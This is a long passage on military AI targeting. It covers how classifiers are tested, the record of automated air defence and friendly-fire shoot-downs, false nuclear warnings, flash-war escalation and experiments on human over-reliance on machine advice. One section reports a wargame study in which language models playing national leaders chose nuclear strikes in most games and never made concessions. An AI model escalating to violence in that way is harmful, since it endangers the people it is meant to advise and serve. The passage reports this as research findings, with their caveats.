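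This makes testing difficult as well as recognition, because scoring a classifier requires knowing the right answers. The MSTAR images were easy to label because the military had parked the vehicles there. Labels for images of people in a war zone may rest on uncertain intelligence, so a test would measure how often the classifier agrees with the people who labelled the images. None of the experiments above tested whether software could tell fighters from civilians, and a score of 99% on radar images of parked vehicles is not evidence that it could.

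### How many trials are enough

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

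Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. In the previous section's example of a town with 100 fighters, the classifier needed a false positive rate of 0.05%. To demonstrate that rate, it would have to be tested on about 6,000 civilians and classify them all correctly. Laboratory tests are much smaller. Van Woerden and colleagues had about 30 test images for each vehicle type, so even a perfect score on one type would have been compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

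The trials also have to be independent, but the images used in them often are not. Shaya notes that radar images of one vehicle taken from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. The 289 vehicle pictures from Ukraine came from only three videos, so for judging the effect of video quality they are closer to three trials than to 289.

The trials have to be run in the conditions where the system will be used. Three thousand trials in a desert without a failure suggest that the failure rate there is probably below 0.1%, but they put no bound on the failure rate in snow. Establishing the same bound separately for ten combinations of terrain and weather would take about 30,000 trials.

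Since nobody can test every condition, engineers look for patterns in the errors they find. Alblas and colleagues tried to automate this search. One model groups the test images by their surroundings, and another describes what each group has in common, so engineers can spot settings where the classifier does badly. With pictures of dogs, the method identified kinds of disturbance that the researchers had added. With military vehicles, the descriptions overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the results did not yet justify fully automated testing.

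### The advocates' reply

Supporters of the technology answer that people make mistakes too. Human analysts correctly identify only 84% of tanks. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". That is not true in general, since the analysts beat Maven at identifying tanks. But machines sometimes detect things that people miss. Kraus recounts a US raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

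Machines can also examine far more images than people can. Pierson says that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than Cold War analysts processed in a year. Suppose that analysts have time for a tenth of the images and find 84% of the tanks in them. They will find about 8% of all the tanks. Software that examines every image will find far more, even if it detects only 60% of the tanks. This is a good argument for using software to search, but a weaker one for letting it fire, because its false alarms also come from the full set of images.

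Models are also improving quickly. On van Woerden and colleagues' 18 vehicle types, early versions of the model family scored between 31% and 35%, while the best recent version scored 88.5%. The recent version also kept more of its accuracy when rain, snow or bars covered the picture. Results from 2021 or 2024 are therefore poor evidence of what the best systems can do now, though Shaya's findings on the effects of new scenes and angles are more recent, dating from November 2026.

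Finally, advocates point out that software is easier to test than people. Engineers can run the same 3,000 images through every new version, whereas a human crew would get tired and remember the answers. But, as Defense One noted, pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from many angles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Simulation can fill some of the gaps, but *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated radar images generalise poorly to real ones. A simulated test could mislead for the same reason. Retraining, which Pierson recommends to keep up with the enemy, also produces a new model, and the old model's 3,000 successes cannot be counted as test results for the new one.

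## The record of automated air defence and missile warning

Air-defence crews have used computers to classify targets in combat since the 1980s, so their record includes what happened when people acted on those classifications. The record is uneven because armed forces often investigate disasters in detail but publish successes mostly as totals or percentages, and they hardly ever count the harmless objects that the same systems tracked but did not engage.

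### Classifying by movement

A radar repeatedly measures an object's position, and a computer works out its speed, height and direction. These are enough to rule out most of what flies, so none of the four best-known systems has to recognise a picture. Phalanx, the ship's gun described earlier, counts an object as a target if it is closing on the ship, could hit it, and is moving within a set range of speeds. It does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), so a friendly aircraft that met these conditions would also count as a target.

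Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, monitors a large area, so it tracks airliners as well as missiles. It combines its own radar tracks with replies from identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders and data from other ships and aircraft. The crew can set rules in advance for how the system should respond to a given combination of speed, height, direction and identity. When a track matches a rule, the system either recommends a response or starts a launch that the crew can still stop, depending on the mode.

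Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and 18 countries operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. It has to distinguish ballistic missiles, which fly steep paths at very high speed, from cruise missiles, drones and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode the crew orders each launch, while in automatic mode the computer launches unless the crew intervenes. In a 2017 essay for the think tank CNAS, the psychologist John Hawley, who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, counts it among the first US tactical systems with what is now called lethal autonomy.

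Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground. The prediction is mostly physics, because once an unguided rocket's motor has burnt out, it falls along a path that a few seconds of radar data can determine. Some accounts say an operator approves launches, while others say the system can fire by itself.

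These simple rules produce false positives. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody. In March 2018 Iron Dome launched about 20 interceptors at what turned out to be machine-gun fire from Gaza, also without causing any deaths.

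### What an interception rate measures

Israel's military reported that Iron Dome stopped about 85% of threatening rockets in the 2012 Gaza campaign and about 90% in the 2014 and 2021 campaigns. For 2012 it counted 1,506 rockets, of which 152 failed at launch, 875 fell in open areas, 58 hit built-up areas and 421 were intercepted. The interceptions make up 88% of the 479 rockets in the last two groups. This rate is a poor measure of how well the system classified rockets, because the 58 may include some that the computer wrongly classified as harmless as well as those that interceptors missed, and intercepting a rocket bound for an empty field still counts as a success.

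The physicist Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put Iron Dome's true success rate at perhaps 5%. He argued from videos of smoke trails that most interceptors approached from the side or behind, where they were unlikely to destroy the rocket's warhead. Israeli engineers replied that amateur videos do not show the last moments of an interception, and that rockets caused much less harm than they had before Iron Dome. Better warnings and shelters could explain some of that improvement. The operations researcher Michael Armstrong compared casualties and damage across campaigns and concluded in 2018 that Iron Dome had stopped most threatening rockets in 2014 but had done worse in 2012 than Israel reported. His finding suggests that Postol's estimate was much too low for 2014, but it does not confirm the official rate of 90%.

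Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War was also disputed. The US Army said Patriot had intercepted most of the Scud missiles it engaged. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the strongest kind of evidence of a destroyed warhead for only about 9% of engagements. Some of the other engagements may also have destroyed warheads, so the true success rate remains uncertain.

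In the worst Patriot failure of that war, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans after a software problem had kept the battery from tracking it, according to the GAO report quoted in The Register (2004). The computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored one tenth with a tiny rounding error. After about 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre, so the radar searched the wrong patch of sky. An afternoon's test would have missed the fault because the battery worked well for the first several hours.

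Patriot did much better in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine ballistic missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that interceptors hit all nine targets, including one aircraft, in the Army's 2016 flight tests. But nine successes in nine trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, and the tally does not include friendly aircraft that the system correctly left alone.

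### Aircraft mistaken for attackers

Five shoot-downs, two of them in the same month-long campaign, show how errors by software, failures of identification and errors by people can combine.

| Shoot-down | Software and sensors | Identification and communications | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988 | Tracked a climbing aircraft correctly | An operator linked a military code to the airliner | The crew believed that a fighter was diving at them |
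| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | Classed the jet as an anti-radiation missile | No friendly reply reached the battery | The crew accepted the label and fired |
| Patriot and a US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Classed the jet as a ballistic missile | IFF was unreliable throughout the campaign | The operator approved the launch without checking |
| Iranian battery and flight PS752, 2020 | Gave directions that were wrong by more than 100° | The battery could not reach its command centre | The crew had misaligned the battery, and the operator fired without permission |
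| USS Gettysburg and a US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | Had faults that affected IFF on many ships | IFF and the data link were failing | The crew did not know about the IFF failure, and the captain ordered fire |

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but several of the crew remembered an F-14 fighter descending towards them. An operator had picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attached it to the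 airliner. After someone announced an F-14, others interpreted the data to fit that identification.

The design of the Vincennes's equipment also mattered, although people often cite the case as proof that a crew can misread good data. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so an officer who wanted to know whether the aircraft was climbing had to compare successive readings on a small screen during a battle. Fogarty recommended changing how altitude was displayed. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines the Vincennes and three other cases, argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to such accidents.

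On 23 March 2003, Patriot software misclassified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery shot down the jet, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The jet's IFF equipment had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

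Ten days later Patriot shot down the F/A-18 described earlier, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board found that the main military IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. It also found that batteries could be cut off from the rest of the air-defence network, so their crews often lacked information they might have used to correct the computer. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

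The crews' training made them less likely to catch such mistakes. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become worse at tracking aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley, who studied the shoot-downs for the Army, argued that the Army had given crews a supervisory job but trained them in routine drills, which didn't give them the expertise to recognise when the computer was wrong. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software and displays as well as training.

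Even a well-trained crew might have leaned towards firing. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list up to thousands of deaths from a missed missile and fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. Under the firing rule set out earlier, 10 deaths against 1,000 gives a threshold of about 1%. Although the slides also record that Iraqi missiles had killed no Patriot crews in combat, a crew that expected chemical warheads could fire on weak evidence and still be acting reasonably by its own estimates.

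Patriot's overall error rate depends on whether friendly-fire incidents are divided by engagements or by friendly flights. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, or two in eleven. Divided by 41,000 friendly flights, the same two incidents give a rate of about 0.005%. Both figures describe the same month, and a supporter or critic of automation could honestly quote either. The 18% figure is more useful for deciding whether to believe a Patriot crew that is about to fire, while the 0.005% figure is closer to the risk a pilot faced on each flight.

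Flight PS752, a Ukrainian Boeing 737, left Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq. Iran expected retaliation but had left its airspace open to airliners. A short-range missile battery shot the plane down, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's civil aviation authority, an agency of the state that shot the plane down, reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the battery without realigning it to north, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be coming from a different direction. The report said the operator reported a target, but the message did not get through, and the operator then fired without the required permission. A Canadian forensic team, which had no access to the battery or its crew, found no evidence of a premeditated attack but held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that allowed the shootdown.

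In the best-documented recent case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the ship's carrier group with drones and cruise missiles, and its crew mistook the returning jet for another cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile fired by the ship passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the 152-page investigation in which the Navy blamed rapid missteps, as well as rushed training and failing equipment.

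TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways and its data link with other forces had deteriorated. The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was down. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group whose air defence it directed. Some of the crew did not hear calls to cease fire, or ignored them.

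Investigators nevertheless concluded that the Gettysburg captain's decision was wrong given all the information available. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Having a human in the loop did not prevent the shoot-down, because the signal that should have exposed the mistake was missing and nobody had noticed.

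### Shoot-downs in the 2026 Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran has added several cases, but the public evidence on their causes is still thin. On 2 March 2026, local time, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. But people familiar with the episode soon told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*) that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, which would mean that a pilot fired the missiles.

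Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before the shoot-down, according to an official cited in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The F/A-18 and F-15E both carry IFF equipment, and nobody has publicly explained why it did not prevent the shoot-down. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports that three Iranian airmen later claimed on state television that their raid in two F-5 jets had caused the confusion.

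On 4 December another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iranian drone and missile threats in the area. The pilot ejected and was in good condition (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The Pentagon now calls such events "incorrect targeting" and is still investigating. *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* (Abraham, 2026) counts at least four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in this war, including this F-16 and the three F-15Es. No public finding attributes any of the four losses to a classifier. They are a reminder that pilots also misidentify aircraft, including types they should know well.

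Software may have played a larger part in an explosion over homes in Bahrain on 9 March, which injured 32 people. The US military called it an Iranian drone strike. Bahrain later said that a Patriot had intercepted a drone there (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026, *Bahrain cites Patriot interception March 9 Iranian drone incident*). In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair used video and the pattern of damage to argue that the warhead of a US-operated Patriot interceptor had caused most of the harm. They thought a malfunction most likely, but also considered that the battery might have fired at a false radar return, a false positive. In July, Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm, still listed both an interceptor and a drone as alleged causes.

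If there was a real drone, the battery classified it correctly, but firing may still have been a mistake. Lewis and colleagues estimate that the explosion was no more than 100 metres above the neighbourhood, and they call an interception that low over houses irresponsible.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

Missile-warning systems also classify what their sensors detect, but they do not fire weapons. They report an attack to people who may have only minutes to decide on a response. Three Cold War false alarms show what can stop people from responding to a mistaken warning.

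On 9 November 1979, screens at the US-Canadian air-defence command and other US command posts showed a large Soviet attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and missile crews went on heightened alert. Officers then checked the radars and satellites directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

On 3 June 1980, the number of incoming missiles shown on American warning screens kept changing in ways that made no sense. A faulty chip in a communications device was inserting 2s where there should have been 0s. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The fault recurred three days later. Both times the false data entered after the sensors had taken their readings, so anyone with access to the original readings could find the mistake.

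Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* describes how the Soviet satellite system Oko reported an American missile launch just after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Oko eventually reported five missiles. Its sensors had apparently registered sunlight reflecting from high clouds as rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction.

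Petrov had no sensor reading that contradicted the alarm, since ground radars would have detected the missiles only later in their flight. He later explained that he distrusted the new system and thought a real American attack was unlikely to start with only five missiles. In the terms used earlier, he combined the alarm with a very low base rate for such attacks. A program could do the same only if its designers had given it a sensible estimate of how a nuclear war would begin, and no one has data on that. These three cases also cannot show how reliably people stop false alarms, because if someone had failed to stop one, the resulting war might have left no one to study it.

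### When two automated defences face each other

During the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983, people had a few minutes to think. The escalation argument is that automated forces on both sides could eliminate that time. Suppose two fleets meet in a crisis with their defences on automatic. One side's drone strays too close, and the other side's system shoots it down. The first side's software classifies the launch as an attack and strikes the ship that fired. That ship's escorts then strike back. People on both sides could die before either government had decided to fight.

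According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars have used the term battlefield "singularity" for a war too fast for people to control, which some Americans call "hyperwar". Competition could push each side towards it even if both would prefer to keep people in charge, because the slower side might lose. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reviews a related worry about "flash wars". The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes while trading programs reacted to one another. Nobody has the power to halt two hostile fleets the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

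The argument about flash wars depends on automated systems that can attack the ship, aircraft or battery that launched a missile, as well as the missile itself. Two ships that each carry a Phalanx cannot start a flash war by themselves, because each gun fires only at objects approaching its own ship. A government that wanted to prevent flash wars could keep purely defensive systems automatic and require a person to order any counterattack.

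It is also unclear how often a lost drone would lead to more violence. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, partly because the strike might have killed many people and the drone had carried no one. No publicly known clash has escalated because two automated systems reacted to each other, so the evidence for the argument comes mostly from games.

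*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a simulated conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. Human players could choose how autonomous their systems were, and some used that choice to signal resolve. The systems' speed then led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. They called the work exploratory, and a single game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

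*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a newer simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly and simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

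Claude used nuclear weapons, at least on the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the setting, as it used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline.

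Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only the side responsible was told that the change was unintentional. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. This supports one claim in the escalation argument, that a malfunction is most dangerous when both sides are already close to all-out war.

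Each model filled only 14 seats, counting two in its game against itself, so GPT-5.2's 64% is nine out of 14. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. No people played the same games for comparison. In an earlier experiment, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive, according to Payne. The models Payne tested are no longer the strongest. A chatbot playing a president is also very different from software that classifies radar tracks, so the results are mainly relevant to using language models as advisers in a crisis.

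Kimball (2026) argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient for nuclear forces, because AI may shorten the time for judgement and narrow the options that leaders see. Kimball proposes technical "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation, and less reliance on prompt retaliation. Relying less on prompt retaliation would give an officer in Petrov's position more time to assess a warning.

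### Why the record transfers poorly to people

Automated defence works best against uncrewed objects, such as rockets and missiles, that move in ways few harmless things do. Every fatal misidentification described above involved a crewed aircraft. The movements of such aircraft can resemble a missile's, especially when the criteria are broad or the battery is out of alignment. The crews of the misidentified aircraft were trying to look friendly or harmless, and most of the aircraft carried equipment for that purpose.

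People on the ground are harder to classify than aircraft. Speed and path do not distinguish fighters from civilians, and civilians carry no device that identifies them as such. False positives also do more harm when the target is a person, and forces hunting for a suspected fighter, unlike a ship under missile fire, can often wait for better information.

A defender of automated weapons could reply that navies have learned to manage the risk by restricting automatic modes to certain areas and times, keeping trained crews beside the weapon, and switching to manual when friendly aircraft are nearby. Operators of other weapons could adopt these practices, but that would not give those weapons the low error rates of missile defence. Even for missile defence, calculating a failure rate would require counts of every threat, every engagement and every harmless object that came within range, and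 armed forces rarely publish all three.

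## Experiments on people who approve or overrule a machine

Armed forces often promise that a person will approve every attack that software recommends. This approval makes attacks safer only if the person catches many of the software's mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct recommendations. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly by giving volunteers advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

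Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the lack of an alert, despite contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the Patriot operator approved a launch at a friendly jet. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. An analyst might overlook an ambulance because the software drew a box only around the truck beside it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement.

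The military experiments below mostly measured errors of commission. The classic evidence on errors of omission comes from aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported that students in a simulated flight task missed events when a very reliable but imperfect aid failed to flag them, and that students with no aid did better.

### Choosing a missile

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose which of the many missiles in the air to send. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether the computer should recommend one. They gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets, once with symbols showing an algorithm's ranking of the three candidate missiles and once without. For half the students,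 the briefing included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

The students decided faster with the ranking but were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right, and took no longer to decide, even though the wrong rankings conflicted with the briefing. Cummings and Guerlain dropped the ranking from their next prototype, in which the computer listed the missiles that could reach the target and left the choice to the operator. They also cite an experiment in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did better than unaided pilots when the advice they received was accurate, and worse when it was wrong.

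### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

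In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct. This made eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

Participants changed 23% of their answers after advice. When the advice came from the AI, the rate varied with their score on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with the technology. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Other effects were smaller. Calling the adviser well tested raised the rate by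 less than two percentage points, and the harder rounds raised it by about four.

These figures measure reliance, which is not always a mistake, since some participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The task was also very hard, and participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one that has been extensively tested.

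Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. The paper's raw figures are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

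Even the higher figures probably understate the problem, because participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch. If participants were as accurate in the experiment as during practice (77% for cadets, 52% for civilians), wrong advice led cadets to abandon roughly 11% of their correct answers and civilians roughly 35% of theirs.

Military training may explain the difference, which remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI knowledge, age and sex. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

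### When nobody can check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task in which participants could not check a robot's advice. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

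| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Judgements reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants did worse than chance when the robot contradicted them. The robot's appearance made little difference, since a plain machine that displayed its advice as text still changed 65% of judgements. Participants rated the robots as more capable than themselves and never learned which answers were right, so they could not easily tell that the advice was worthless.

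Participants who reversed their first answer had been about 50% confident in it, compared with about 66% for those who stood firm, so they were not obeying blindly. Deferring to a more capable partner when unsure is reasonable, but their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was more capable. Participants also became about 16 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when the robot happened to agree. Random agreement is no evidence that an answer is right, so this is an extreme case of the mistaken confidence in a second check described earlier.

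People reversed their judgements far more often in response to the robot than the West Point cadets did in response to the AI. The participants and tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that the cadets could look at the aircraft again and compare it with a guide. The civilians in the aircraft study had the same guide but were swayed more often than the cadets, which suggests that a reviewer also needs the skill to use the evidence.

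### Human advisers and rejected advice

People may defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives on a five-point scale. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of those with a robot changed their answer, as did 48% of those with a human. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. No group answered three times without advice, so some of these changes may have come from being asked repeatedly. Still, the result gives little reason to think that cadets judged more independently with a human adviser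 than with a robot.

Horowitz and Kahn's participants were most willing to follow a well-tested human analyst, but when neither adviser had finished testing, they followed the AI more often than the human.

The strongest evidence that soldiers distrust machines comes from Israeli experiments with a close replica of a real targeting decision-support system, described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that the 2,015 Israeli military personnel studied showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software.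 The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This result seriously challenges the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a computer proposes. The participants were military personnel and the software was realistic, so the experiment is more relevant to targeting than a memory game with a robot. But approving fewer strikes is an error only if the strikes were justified. Where many civilians would die, the law may require extra caution about a machine's recommendation. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

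Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the civilians', but these figures are probably much too high because the researchers count an answer left unchanged after correct advice as a rejection of that advice. The cadets had 516 rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about half of them. The researchers count 229 rejections of correct advice, but in most of those rounds the cadet's answer was probably already right and didn't need to change.

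Rejecting a machine's good advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes shoot-down, described earlier, as an example. A reviewer who distrusts the machine may dismiss a warning that civilians have entered a building. People's reliance on a machine can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and later drifted back to their old habits.

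### Remedies

One popular proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues' participants did this in every trial and still reversed most of the judgements that the robot contradicted. The records would at least let an armed force work out how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the machine's judgement, and whether the changes are improvements. Stronger measures may do more. One is "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by delaying the advice or showing it only on request. It reduced overtrust in a meal-planning experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Holbrook and colleagues cite, but nobody knows whether it would work as well in a command post.

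Warnings about a system's limits have had mixed results. People followed the robot even though it said it could be wrong. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. A display that showed how uncertain the software was about each target could be more useful than these general descriptions, but only if its confidence scores were well calibrated. The Air Force trial described earlier shows that such scores can be badly wrong.

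Explanations can also affect how people respond to a machine's recommendations. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap between the software and the human officers by making people more willing to approve the software's targets. This is an improvement only if the additional targets were good ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

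The evidence for training comes mostly from comparisons between groups. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could increase reliance. People with a positive view of AI also seemed more likely to be misled by its guidance in an experiment on telling real faces from synthetic ones, according to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*. None of these studies tested training directly by teaching a random half of its participants about a system's known failures and then comparing them with the other half.

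Such training could become more important as software improves. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who almost never see the software make a mistake may stop checking for one, so training would have to include deliberate errors.

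None of these experiments varied the number of cases people reviewed per hour, so the closest evidence on limiting it comes from research on time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that medical participants who judged pathology images relied more on AI advice when they were short of time, and that time pressure seemed to worsen the effect of wrong advice. But AI advice also seemed to offset some of the accuracy lost to time pressure. A commander could therefore see hurried reviewers get better average results with AI even as they became less able to catch its mistakes. This is a reason to worry about the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza, although a pathology experiment cannot show how many errors those reviews missed.

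### From the laboratory to a command post

Most of the participants were volunteers or students, and no one died because of their mistakes. Officers who know the area and will answer for the result may take more care, but they may also be tired, frightened or under pressure from superiors. Professional skill does not guarantee that people will resist a machine's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

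In the aircraft and robot experiments, about half of the advice was wrong, and no army would knowingly field a classifier that bad. If Lyell and Coiera's finding applies to targeting, reviewers might be more likely to follow any given mistake when the software is usually right. They could still follow fewer mistakes in total, because the software would make fewer.

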